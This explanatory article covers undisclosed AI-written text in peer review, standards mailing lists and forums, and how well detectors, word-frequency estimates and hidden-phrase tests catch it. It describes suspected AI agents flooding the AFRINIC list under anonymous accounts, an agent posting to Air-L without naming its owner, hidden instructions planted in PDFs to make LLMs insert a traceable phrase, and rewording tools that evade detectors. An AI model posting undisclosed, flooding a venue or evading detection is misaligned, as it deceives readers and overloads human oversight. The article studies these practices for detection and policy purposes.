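# Undisclosed AI participants in scientific forums, peer review and technical communities

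## What is an undisclosed AI participant, and why does it matter who wrote a text?

Undisclosed AI participation means that a person or automated account contributes to a discussion with text written wholly or largely by AI, without telling the readers. The AI is a large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which produces text in response to instructions. LLM text now appears in peer reviews of research papers, grant assessments, discussion forums and the mailing lists where engineers agree on internet standards. The designers of these venues assumed that a person would write each contribution.

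In July 2026, objections to one proposal flooded the policy mailing list of AFRINIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Africa. A co-chair of the policy group, El-Nakhal (2026), in *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior on AFPUB-2026-ASN-001-DRAFT02*, complained that some opponents had "possibly" used AI to keep up a "systematic, repetitive, hollow" exchange. In the same thread, another participant, Ben Roberts, described a set of anonymous Gmail accounts that repeated whole paragraphs word for word and never said hello. Roberts thought it very likely that AI agents ran the accounts, perhaps one agent for all of them. (An AI agent is an LLM set up to act over many steps, such as reading a list and posting to it, with little or no human prompting.) Nobody in the thread proved this, and Roberts acknowledged that people might be writing the posts. El-Nakhal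 also recalled a similar but slower episode on the list in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so this kind of flood can happen without AI.

### From AI assistance to AI agents

The argument on the AFRINIC list kept shifting between different kinds of AI use. In AI-assisted text, a person makes the judgments and writes most of the text, and the LLM polishes, translates or helps with research. Hardly anyone on the list minded that, and Roberts mentioned having used Claude to analyse the list's traffic. A writer who doesn't disclose such help hides little, because the views still belong to the person who signed the message. This is not undisclosed AI participation, though it can break the rules of a venue that bans LLMs outright.

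AI-generated text is text whose wording comes wholly or mostly from an AI system, whoever posts it. Typically, a person asks an LLM for a review or a reply and submits the result under their own name. If they don't disclose this, readers credit them with wording, and often opinions, that came from the LLM.

The line between assisted and generated text is blurry and probably can't be drawn exactly. Several people who commented on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a March 2026 notice on the discussion forum LessWrong, dictate a draft, have an LLM clean up the transcript, and then edit the result themselves. A LessWrong moderator put the boundary somewhere between an LLM that suggests changes to scattered sentences and one that rewrites several in a row.

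When an agent has its own account, no person does the posting, and readers may be unaware that the poster is a machine, unaware of who owns it, or both. An account can disclose that it is an AI and still leave nobody to answer for its posts. On 15 October 2026, an agent using the name Velvet Vale posted to Air-L, the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). The message, *Introduction* (Velvet Vale, 2026), said that an AI had written it and that the agent had been reading the list for several weeks, but it did not name the agent's creator. Ten minutes later, Julian Hopkins of the University of Glasgow replied that the creator should be making the introduction. The list's administrators had already refused the agent once, according to Huxiu's *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026), and they removed it the same day.

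In *Slow summer*, a thread on the policy list of ARIN, AFRINIC's North American counterpart, Burns (2026) observed that an AI can reach a mailing list through a real person who echoes it, or can post directly "in the guise of a real person". Burns later asked whether this difference matters. It may well not matter for the quality of the text, but it does for accountability, since other members can question the person who pasted the text and a chair can suspend them.

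### What each kind of venue assumes

A large AI conference receives thousands of papers at a single deadline. The organisers assign each paper to a few reviewers, who score it and write a report, and an area chair oversees those reviewers and recommends a decision. Many reviewers are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other papers as a condition of submitting their own and who may want to finish quickly. Journals are slower. An editor picks two or three specialists for each manuscript and may send them a revised version months later. Authors usually don't learn who reviewed them, so they have to trust that each reviewer knows the field, formed a view independently of the other reviewers, and kept the unpublished manuscript confidential. A reviewer who pastes the manuscript into an outside company's chatbot may breach that confidentiality even if the review is good.

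Grant panels use a similar process to decide which research to fund. Specialists score written applications and often meet to debate the ranking. Confidentiality matters even more here, because an application describes work that nobody has done yet and that a rival could take up. The panel also has less to check, so it has to guess whether the plan is promising and whether the team can carry it out.

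Forums have fewer requirements for joining. On LessWrong, a moderator reviews a newcomer's first post; once moderators have approved a user, that user's posts go live immediately and readers vote on them. Many people write under pseudonyms, which causes little trouble as long as the same person keeps using the name over the years. Air-L is stricter about identity. AoIR's *Mailing List Rules and Etiquette* forbids anonymous posts, requires a real full name and lets the association ask for a CV.

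Standards lists are the most open. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works in groups that its own guide calls "really just a mailing list with a bit of supervision". Anyone can subscribe and post without permission or an account. The IETF expects participants to take part as individuals, even when an employer pays them to be there. There are no votes, so the chairs judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus". *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014) explains that they do this by weighing objections, not counting supporters. Even a hundred messages of support don't establish consensus while a sound technical objection remains unanswered. The archives are public, so confidentiality isn't a concern, but the procedure does need people who can explain their objections when a chair asks.

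### Why readers care who wrote a text

The fullest argument for caring who wrote a text is TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which LessWrong's moderators have since drawn on for their rules. TsviBT argues that if two people publish identical texts after different trains of thought, the difference in thinking still matters to readers. Most of what people tell one another is too much work to verify, so listeners take sentences as assertions. By asserting something, a speaker implies that they believe it, that they came to believe it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, and that they will take questions about it. Listeners also keep a rough record of how often each speaker is right about each subject. Someone who posts LLM output and then blames the LLM for a mistake has been falsifying that record.

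Who wrote a text matters when someone asks a follow-up question. A reviewer who wrote that a paper's comparison is too weak can say which comparison would have been strong enough, but someone who pasted that sentence from an LLM has to invent a reason or go back to the LLM for one.

Part of the essay rests on the claim, which TsviBT dates to 2025, that there is no mind behind an LLM's words. Some academic work points the same way. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes LLM output as often correct but produced by a system that neither forms beliefs nor has anything at stake. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits what people's testimony left behind without gaining the standing of a witness, because it is not a speaker who takes responsibility. Philosophers could dispute whether LLMs have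 beliefs for a long time, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the answer. TsviBT also makes a weaker point that is enough: even if LLMs have minds, their text is not the poster's testimony, and readers who take it for that are mistaken. TsviBT grants that the objection weakens the more the poster rewrites the text.

The best reply is that a poster can take responsibility for a text whatever tool produced it. On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), another standards body, Gropper (2026) called it "fundamentally unfair" to restrict the tools of someone who takes full responsibility for a post. On this view, an offensive post should damage the poster's reputation just as much whatever tool they used. That at least partly answers the testimony argument, provided the poster has read the text closely enough to mean it. But Gropper conceded that lists have no way to enforce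 responsibility. A spammer also has little reputation at stake, since they can create a new email address in seconds, as Kyle Den Hartog had pointed out in the same thread.

Readers also have limited time. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of writing used to act as a rough filter. A plausible paper or review took expertise and time, so few people produced one idly. LLMs have removed much of that effort without reducing the effort of checking by as much, and every reader has to repeat the checking. Filtering works only as long as the community has enough time to check all the texts it receives. AoIR's *Mailing List* page puts Air-L at over 7,500 subscribers. If each of them gave two minutes to a message, the list would spend 250 hours on something an LLM can write in seconds. Steve Capell, writing in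 the W3C thread, expected most members to unsubscribe before putting up with many such messages.

Ma doubts that better models will fix the imbalance. Paper mills and careless authors will go on using whatever gets past the filter, and an improvement in generation yields many more texts at once, whereas checking must be done one text at a time. This is persuasive for long arguments in prose, but much less so for work that a computer can check, such as a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. The argument about the burden of checking is also really about volume, since a person who tirelessly posts bad arguments imposes the same burden, and a short AI-written message with a new point imposes almost none. Taken alone, the argument supports limits on length and repetition better than it supports a duty to disclose. Disclosure adds a hint about where to spend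 attention, since readers still tend to take careful prose as a sign that somebody took care.

Readers may also mistake one source's opinion for several independent ones. TsviBT imagines David, who wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. David does not know that Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve. The same thing can happen in peer review without any ill will. If two reviewers separately paste a paper into the same LLM, the area chair may receive the same mistake under two names.

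Standards lists have had a simple defence against people who recruit others to repeat their objections. Resnick imagines a participant who has lost an argument and recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post the same objection. The chair asks each of them whether they have anything to add to the earlier discussion, hears nothing, and can then declare rough consensus despite their objections. This works because the recruits have no answer to give, whereas an AI agent nearly always would. A chair facing a hundred agents would have to read a hundred fluent replies to find out whether any contained a new point. It would still be right to weigh objections rather than count them, but the chair would no longer have a quick way to tell which ones add nothing.

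### The case for judging the content alone

During the AFRINIC flood, Mike Burns argued the opposite: "It is the arguments that matter, not the speaker." Medoye (2026) quotes his case in full in *Request to Pause the AI Generated Posting*. Burns considered rejecting an argument because an AI wrote it a form of ad hominem, the fallacy of attacking the speaker instead of what they said. He condemned swamping a list, which he compared to a denial-of-service attack, in which junk traffic knocks a website offline. He thought moderators should deal with that and treat every other post as if the poster had written it. Medoye agreed that how people prepared their words "is a wrong test".

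Language differences strengthen the case for allowing AI-assisted writing. AFRINIC's members come from many countries and conduct their business in English, so even El-Nakhal accepted AI for summarising and proofreading. A ban on AI wording would most affect the people who already struggle most to be heard. Burns (2026), in *Request to Pause the AI Generated Posting*, was replying to Gugu Dhlamini, who defended AI-assisted drafting by saying, "The software is not participating in the PDWG [AFRINIC's policy working group]. I am." Frediani (2026), in *Slow summer*, would let people polish their text with AI as long as a human reviews and sends it, but saw no sense in AI systems posting to a list meant for human discussion.

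Suspicion of bots can also drive people away. Gropper once joined an online community, read along for a while and posted a single message. The members dismissed it as a bot's, and Gropper left. In El-Nakhal's thread, Lu Heng argued that the regulars on a list, left to themselves, become a clique that decides whose language and identity count, so keeping a list human is not enough to keep it open. Lu wanted a web page for each disputed clause, with the arguments for and against side by side and an AI grouping repeated arguments.

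### A claim to check and a judgment to trust

Which side is right depends a good deal on the sentence being judged. The AFRINIC proposal concerned AS-SETs, named groups of networks that operators use to build filters for internet traffic. Its supporters said that different databases can hold different groups under the same name, which makes tools return wrong or empty filters. Anyone can check this, so Burns is right about claims of this kind, and it makes no difference whether an engineer, an LLM or a troll points out the clash. The same is true of a reviewer's remark that an equation has the wrong sign. Noah, a participant who told the list he had had enough of the AI posts, relied on the same principle when he asked in that thread what AI-generated argument could possibly change the facts.

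Whether a mandatory naming rule is proportionate to the problem is harder to judge without knowing who is speaking. If an operator writes that the change would be a heavy burden on a small network, other members cannot easily test the claim. It carries weight only if its author runs such a network and has thought about the change. Asking who wrote it is not a fallacy, because the author's position is the evidence. Reviews of papers contain many such claims. Novelty and significance, as Ma notes, depend partly on what a field already knows and cares about, and a score of four out of ten contains no argument.

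Validity, or whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, falls on Burns's side in principle, because anyone can check it. But according to Ma, much of the effort of checking goes into tracing a long chain of reasoning through methods and unstated assumptions. An area chair with a stack of papers won't redo that work and relies on the reviewer having done it. Until checking takes little effort, the chair has to take the reviewer's judgment of validity on trust. None of this counts against a reviewer who thinks in Portuguese and has an LLM write the English, because the judgment is still hers and she can defend it when the area chair asks.

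## How well can AI-written text be detected?

An area chair who receives a fluent review often can't tell whether the reviewer worked out the criticisms and had an LLM tidy the English, or gave the paper to an LLM and submitted the result. People who know LLM writing well can often recognise it, but no conference could ask them to read tens of thousands of reviews, so organisers use software. Current software catches nearly everything an LLM writes from a plain request and rarely flags text that a person wrote unaided. It is much less reliable on text that a person wrote and an LLM polished.

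### Classifiers that score one text

Most AI-text detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell human-written texts from AI-written ones. Pangram, a commercial product, is the detector researchers now use most widely. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how its developers take human-written texts and have an LLM write a "mirror" of each, on the same topic and of about the same length. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives an example in which the LLM is asked to review the same business as a customer did, with the same star rating and a similar word count. Without this pairing, a classifier could score well just by learning that the AI texts in its training set were shorter or covered different topics.

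The developers then run the trained classifier over a large pool of other human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags. They make mirrors of those too, add both to the training set and train again. This reduced false positives even on email, which the developers had deliberately left out of the training set.

The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1. In *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of one recent version, a score of 0.25 or less counts as human, 0.75 or more as AI, and anything between as lightly or moderately AI-assisted. The score estimates how much AI has shaped the wording, not the probability that somebody broke a rule.

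Raising a detector's cut-off reduces false accusations but leaves more AI text undetected. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can accept, then compare detectors at that rate. They tested this approach on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four 2025 LLMs. Of the three commercial detectors and one open-source detector, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, résumés and customer reviews, but none came from scientific writing.

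### Tests on newer models and on scientific text

Newer LLMs have not made text written from a simple prompt much harder to detect. In a small check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero correctly labelled 200 human texts and 200 from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The research group Epoch AI ran a more demanding test on the detector versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages written by 99 authors before 2022 and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages of about the same length. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, while a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. Of the 297 AI passages written from a short prompt, Pangram missed none and GPTZero missed two.

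The results changed when the LLMs imitated a particular author's style. Pangram then missed 10% of the AI passages and GPTZero missed 11%, and both missed about a quarter of those in scientific writing. Scientific prose is probably harder to classify because its conventions leave writers fewer choices, and detectors can use only those choices to tell AI text from human text.

By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no errors in 495 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean hundreds of people wrongly flagged at a large conference. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents. That lowers the plausible ceiling to about 0.03%, though the test is not fully independent because one member of the team works at Pangram.

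The team mainly wanted to know whether a general-purpose LLM could do the same job if shown a text and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one human document. So an editor no longer needs a specialised detector, and an LLM will also give reasons for its answer. But an LLM asked to check a review this way may also identify the anonymous reviewer, which most editors won't expect. With a similar prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), none of which had ever been public.

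Detectors have been less reliable on mathematics. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took papers from 2019 to 2021, removed one passage at a time and had an LLM rewrite it from the rest of the paper. Given text extracted from the PDFs, Pangram 4 caught 69% of the ordinary prose written by frontier models, but only 32% of the proofs. Pangram's developers had left mathematics out of their evaluation. The proofs did contain detectable signs of AI authorship, since a detector that Huang's team trained on images of the page caught 92% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Reviews contain far less mathematics than proofs do, and on a set of conference reviews the same detector caught practically every AI-written one.

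Researchers have also built detectors for peer reviews, and these can score almost perfectly on their makers' own tests. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports 99.6% accuracy. Its human reviews all date from 2016 and 2017, and its AI reviews came from three LLMs, so the test reviews closely resemble the ones the detector learned from. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage by training review classifiers on the output of several LLMs and testing them on one left out of the training. With Llama 3.1 left out, one classifier caught only 45% of the reviews that model wrote from a basic prompt. Another classifier, tested on Qwen 3, wrongly flagged 11.5% of the human reviews that Qwen had merely polished. Conference organisers always face this problem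 because they don't know which LLMs their reviewers will use.

Nearly all of these false positive rates were also measured on text written before ChatGPT, because that is the only way to be sure no LLM was involved. The people under suspicion today, however, are writing after years of reading LLM prose. When Desai and colleagues tested 1,000 recent news articles, several LLMs flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human, and nobody could be certain whether Pangram or the LLMs were right.

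### Human writing that an LLM has polished

Many venues let reviewers use an LLM to improve their wording but not to supply the criticisms. To test whether such a rule is enforceable, Saha and colleagues assembled 50,156 reviews. They started with 3,499 human-written reviews from between 2013 and 2017, then had LLMs write more reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. For some, the LLM saw only the paper and the conference's guidelines. For others, it expanded a person's main points into a full review, or was told to fix the grammar and flow of a finished human review without changing the content.

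The team ran five detectors on these reviews. Three were open-source programs that measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The best of them caught about 70% of the fully AI-written reviews in the harder part of the test, which used newer LLMs and more varied prompts. Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero caught at least 95%. Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%.

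Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Both detectors also have a "Mixed" label, which the team leniently counted as not AI. Pangram labelled roughly another fifth of the polished reviews "Mixed", and GPTZero labelled only about one in ten human. The team points out that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That is a worst case because it assumes that every reviewer wrote their own review and then had an LLM polish it, but even a tenth as many wrongful accusations would be hard to defend.

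An honest reviewer's risk of being flagged also depended on which LLM they used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3. If the instructions didn't forbid new content, or the reviewer attached the paper, the LLM often added its own points, and Pangram labelled about 20% of such reviews "AI". It is hard to call all of those false positives, because the LLM had supplied some of the criticism even though the reviewer meant to follow the rule.

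A total ban on LLMs avoids this problem because it also covers polished reviews. But the ban would be hard to enforce, since Pangram labelled about three quarters of the polished reviews as human.

Huang and colleagues have since improved on this by training a detector that treats LLM-polished text as a separate class. On the same set of reviews, it labelled at most 2.3% of the polished ones AI-generated, while still catching at least 96% of the LLM-written ones. When they ran it on real papers from the preprint server arXiv, it classified at most 1.1% of passages in any month as polished, but up to 31.1% as AI-generated. Huang's team suspects that people now use LLMs for much more than polishing. The polished texts that researchers produce for training may also differ from those people produce in practice. The team now counts polished text as human in its public demonstration.

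Software that rewords AI text to disguise it can make detection harder, but the effect varies a lot. Jabarian and Imas found that one such tool hardly affected Pangram. With a different tool, Saha and colleagues found that the share of AI reviews Pangram labelled "AI" fell from 100% to 45%, although it labelled most of the others "Mixed". Using the same tool to reword honest reviewers' polished reviews raised the share that GPTZero flagged from 3% to 66%.

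### Writers working in a second language

Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. Detectors at the time relied heavily on predictability as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words and safe constructions, which are predictable.

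Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the same 91 essays, according to Masrour and colleagues. This is the company's own figure, and it is weak evidence because with only 91 essays, the true false positive rate could still be around 3%. The essays have also been public for years, and the company itself warns that anyone can train a detector on a published benchmark. Still, the improvement is probably real, because Pangram, unlike those early detectors, doesn't work by measuring predictability. Its developers say version 3.3 produces fewer false positives on non-native English than the previous version, so some of the problem had lasted into 2026.

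Translation can still cause false positives. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.17% on academic writing put through Google Translate, against 0.02% for academic English in general, though the first figure reflects a single error in only 600 texts. When it announced the new version, the company acknowledged a slight rise in such errors. Saha and colleagues found that translating a review with an LLM led to false flags about as often as polishing did, whereas corrections like those made by the grammar checker Grammarly did not. These writers now seem to be at risk of false flags less because of their own English than because of the tools they use to improve it.

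### How often a flag is right

An area chair would want to know how likely it is that a flagged review really is AI-written. This can't be worked out from the rates above alone, because it also depends on how many of the reviews are AI-written. Suppose a conference has 75,800 reviews and uses a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human-written ones. These detection rates are illustrative and don't describe any particular product.

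| Share of reviews that are AI-written | AI-written reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13,644 | 303 | about 98% |
| 1% | 682 | 375 | about 65% |

In the first case, there are 15,160 AI-written reviews and 60,640 human ones, so false flags are a small fraction of all flags. In the second, there are only 758 AI-written reviews and more human ones that could be wrongly flagged. With the same detector, about one in three flagged reviewers in the second case is innocent.

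The false positive rate matters just as much. If 1% of reviews were AI-written and the false positive rate were 3%, roughly what Pangram and GPTZero showed on human-written reviews polished with an LLM, fewer than a quarter of the flags would be right. At 1 in 10,000, the rate Pangram's makers have published, about 99% would be right. That lower rate is for untouched human text, so a conference that lets reviewers polish with an LLM would be wrong to quote it.

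### Estimating the AI share of a whole collection

If the aim is only to learn how common AI text is, nobody has to judge individual reviews at all. Liang and another group of colleagues showed how in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of reviews from AI conferences. The method treats the collection as a mixture in which a share *a* of the text comes from AI and the remaining 1 − *a* from people. First the researchers measure how often various words occur in reviews from before ChatGPT, and then how often the same words occur in reviews that they have an LLM write. Call the probability of a given sentence *h* under the human pattern and *m* under the AI pattern. In the mixture its probability is

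(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *m*

The researchers multiply these probabilities together over all the sentences in the collection, and their estimate is the value of *a* that makes the product largest.

Suppose, using invented figures, that "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.4% of sentences in the new reviews. The estimated AI share of the new sentences is then 10%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Yet any one sentence containing the word is still more likely to be human than not, since people wrote about 9 of every 14 such sentences. The 10% estimate can be quite accurate even though nobody could say which sentences AI wrote. Real estimates use many words, which improves the estimate of the overall share much more than the judgment of any one review, so the method can't establish that a particular reviewer used AI.

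Liang's group estimated that LLMs had changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at the conferences they studied, not counting light editing. The estimate depends on the assumption that human writing has stayed the same. If reviewers pick up "meticulous" from reading LLM prose, the estimate goes up even if no more of them are using an LLM.

Researchers can also estimate the share by running a classifier on every text and counting the flags, provided they have some check on its errors. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained one on 2021 reviews for ICLR, another AI conference, and applied it to later years. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022 and none of 1,887 from 2023, when few reviewers can have been using an LLM. A general tendency to flag too much is therefore unlikely to explain the many flags in later years, though a change in how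 people write still could. Comparing two groups from the same year avoids most of this problem, because a change in everyone's style would affect both groups alike. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, did this with Pangram at ICML 2026, where some reviewers were banned from using LLMs and others could use them for limited purposes.

### The hidden-phrase test

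To act against individual reviewers, ICML 2026 used a method that does not depend on writing style, developed by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. The organisers pick a random phrase from a long list and add an instruction, invisible to human readers, to the paper's PDF that tells an LLM to use the phrase in its review. If a reviewer uploads the PDF to an LLM and copies out the answer, the submitted review will contain the phrase, which the organisers search for.

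In one version, the phrase was an invented citation that combined one of 9,999 common surnames with one of 11 years, giving 109,989 possibilities. With the best way of hiding the instruction, the citation appeared in 98.6% of the LLM-written reviews.

The hidden-phrase test has an advantage over a classifier in how it produces false positives. A classifier may repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles an LLM's. In the hidden-phrase test, the organisers pick the phrase at random, independently of the review. If an honest review happens to contain *k* phrases from a list of *W*, the chance that one of them is the phrase drawn for that paper is *k*/*W*, regardless of who wrote the review or in what style.

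An organiser with 10,000 reviews will want to limit the chance of falsely flagging even one of them (the family-wise error rate). The textbook method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. If the organiser accepts a 5% chance overall, each review is allowed a 5 in a million chance of a false flag. But a single accidental match with the list of citations already has a chance of about 9 in a million, so the test could never flag anybody. Rao and colleagues instead count how many phrases from the list occur across all the reviews. If ten honest reviews each contained one, the chance of any false flag would be at most 10/109,989, or about 1 in 11,000. If the count is too high for the chosen limit, their procedure sets aside some reviews or phrases, without looking at which phrases were drawn, until the limit is met.

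*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ICML 2026 organisers drew two phrases per paper from a list of 170,000. The odds of drawing any particular pair are below one in ten billion. The organisers put the chance that coincidence would cause even one review to be wrongly flagged under the no-LLM rule at 0.0001. A reviewer might also spot the hidden instruction to use the phrases and mention it in the review, so a person read every flagged review before the conference acted on it. The conference then rejected papers by many of the reviewers concerned.

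The test misses many cases. Shortly before the submission deadline, most LLMs followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and the organisers concede that a reviewer who knew about it could easily get around it. They expected to catch only the most careless cases, so the 795 reviews they flagged are a minimum.

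A match is very strong evidence that an LLM processed the PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review. It doesn't show how much of the review the LLM wrote, and Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The method also requires organisers to hand out a document in which they can hide a phrase, so it can't be used on a mailing list where people write in about whatever they like.

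### Whose ideas, and who posted them

In August 2026 the AI-text detector Pangram labelled an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". The newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece by saying that the argument was Druckenmiller's own, which a detector of AI wording cannot check. Detectors have the same limitation in peer review. A classifier will probably flag a review if the reviewer read the paper closely, reached a verdict and had an LLM write it up, but pass one if the reviewer asked an LLM for the criticisms and rewrote them in their own words.

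*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for AI-generated ideas. An LLM first reduces a document to an outline of what each part does and roughly what it says, which removes most of the original wording. A classifier then uses the outline to judge whether the ideas came from a human or an AI. The team trained the classifier on a million web documents that Pangram had labelled wholly human or wholly AI, assuming that the ideas in such documents came from the same source as the words.

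Desai and colleagues tested a detector of AI-generated ideas on AI-written documents based on human plans of increasing detail. It flagged 95% of the documents when the human supplied only a topic and 7% when the human supplied a full outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines. On 50 short stories that people wrote from AI-made outlines, the team's detector flagged 68% and Pangram 8%. They report that GPT-6.1 Sol, given only a prompt, judges the source of ideas correctly 90% of the time, slightly better than their specialised detector.

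A text therefore carries some evidence of who had the ideas, but not nearly enough to support an accusation. Missing a third of the stories is a high error rate, and fiction leaves far more room for invention than a review does. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, the detector is more likely to label a text as AI when it claims more than its evidence supports or gives figures without the context to check them, but many hurried human reviewers also write this way. Even correctly identifying where the ideas came from would not show whether the reviewer had checked them and agreed.

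None of these methods can tell a person from an agent either. If a person pastes an LLM's reply into a mailing list and an agent posts the same reply unprompted, the two messages will get the same score. Ben Roberts's suspicion on the AFRINIC list rested mostly on how the accounts behaved. A moderator who wants to know whether a person or an agent runs an account has to look at its behavior, or find the account's owner and ask.

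## How many peer reviews are written by AI?

At ICLR, one of the largest AI conferences, an LLM wrote roughly one in five of the reviews for 2026, and more than half showed some sign of AI use. Researchers have measured only a few journals, and most of those have lower rates. All of these figures depend on the detection method and on how much AI involvement a review needs to be counted. For ICLR 2024, three research teams estimated 7%, 11% and 16%.

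### The first conferences after ChatGPT

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied their word-frequency method to the first reviews that four AI conferences collected after ChatGPT came out. They estimated that LLMs had substantially modified 6.5% of the sentences at CoRL, a robotics conference, 9.1% at NeurIPS, 10.6% at ICLR and 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The same method gives between 1.6% and 2.4% for the previous year's reviews at the first three conferences, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, so one or two percentage points of each figure are probably error. The EMNLP estimate is the least certain because the team had no earlier EMNLP reviews for comparison.

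The method's estimate of AI text hardly changed when the team had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in human reviews. When ChatGPT expanded bullet-point outlines into full reviews, the method counted nearly all of the result as AI text. Liang and colleagues said they did not believe that many reviewers were generating whole reviews. They found more AI text in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and in those from reviewers who rated their own confidence low or seldom replied to authors. This pattern suggests haste, though the team made no claim about the cause.

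*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) counted reviews instead of sentences. The team ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and classed a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero put the probability of a human author below 50%. They subtracted the average share that GPTZero flagged in the years before ChatGPT, which left 15.8%, or 4,428 reviews. Of the submissions, 49.4% received at least one review that GPTZero flagged. The 15.8% is a minimum because the team did not adjust for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

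### The ICLR 2026 scan

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, submitted work to ICLR 2026 and suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews he got back. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Naddaf, 2025), a news story in *Nature*, reports that he found them "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and that they contained requests for statistical analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally ask for. Neubig needed help to prove it, so he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the submissions and reviews. Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram Labs, replied the next day. ICLR puts its reviews online, including those of rejected papers, so Pangram needed no special access.

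*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), published on 18 November, reports results from Pangram's detector. The detector classified each review as fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. It labelled 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Each paper had about four reviews, so if the fully AI-generated ones were distributed at random, around 60% of papers received at least one. The assumption of random distribution is reasonable because it also gives a figure close to the 49.4% at ICLR 2024.

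Pangram sells the detector and benefits from a high figure, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. However, Emi also reported running the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that there were over 10,000 of these reviews and that only 12 were marked as AI-edited to any degree. False positives on purely human writing therefore can't explain much of the 21%.

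Reviews that people write themselves and then polish with an LLM are a bigger worry. Saha and colleagues found that 3.1% of such reviews were wrongly flagged as AI-written. If the ICLR scan made errors at that rate, and everyone who wrote their own review had an LLM polish it, the true share of AI-written reviews would still be above 18%. The 21% estimate is less secure if many reviewers let the LLM add its own criticisms, which raised the rate of wrong flags to about 20% in the same tests. If a quarter of the ICLR reviews were produced this way, they would account for 5 of the 21 percentage points.

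The scan also seems to have missed some clearly LLM-generated reviews, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post. Authors had spotted several suspicious reviews without using software. One reviewer had pasted in an LLM's whole answer, including its opening remarks to the user. Another complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the LLM couldn't read the figures.

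ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports that the conference's organisers put all 76,139 reviews through two detectors and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. It doesn't say how many reviews both detectors flagged, so the result can't be compared with Pangram's figure. The retrospective calls the accuracy of detectors "far from perfect".

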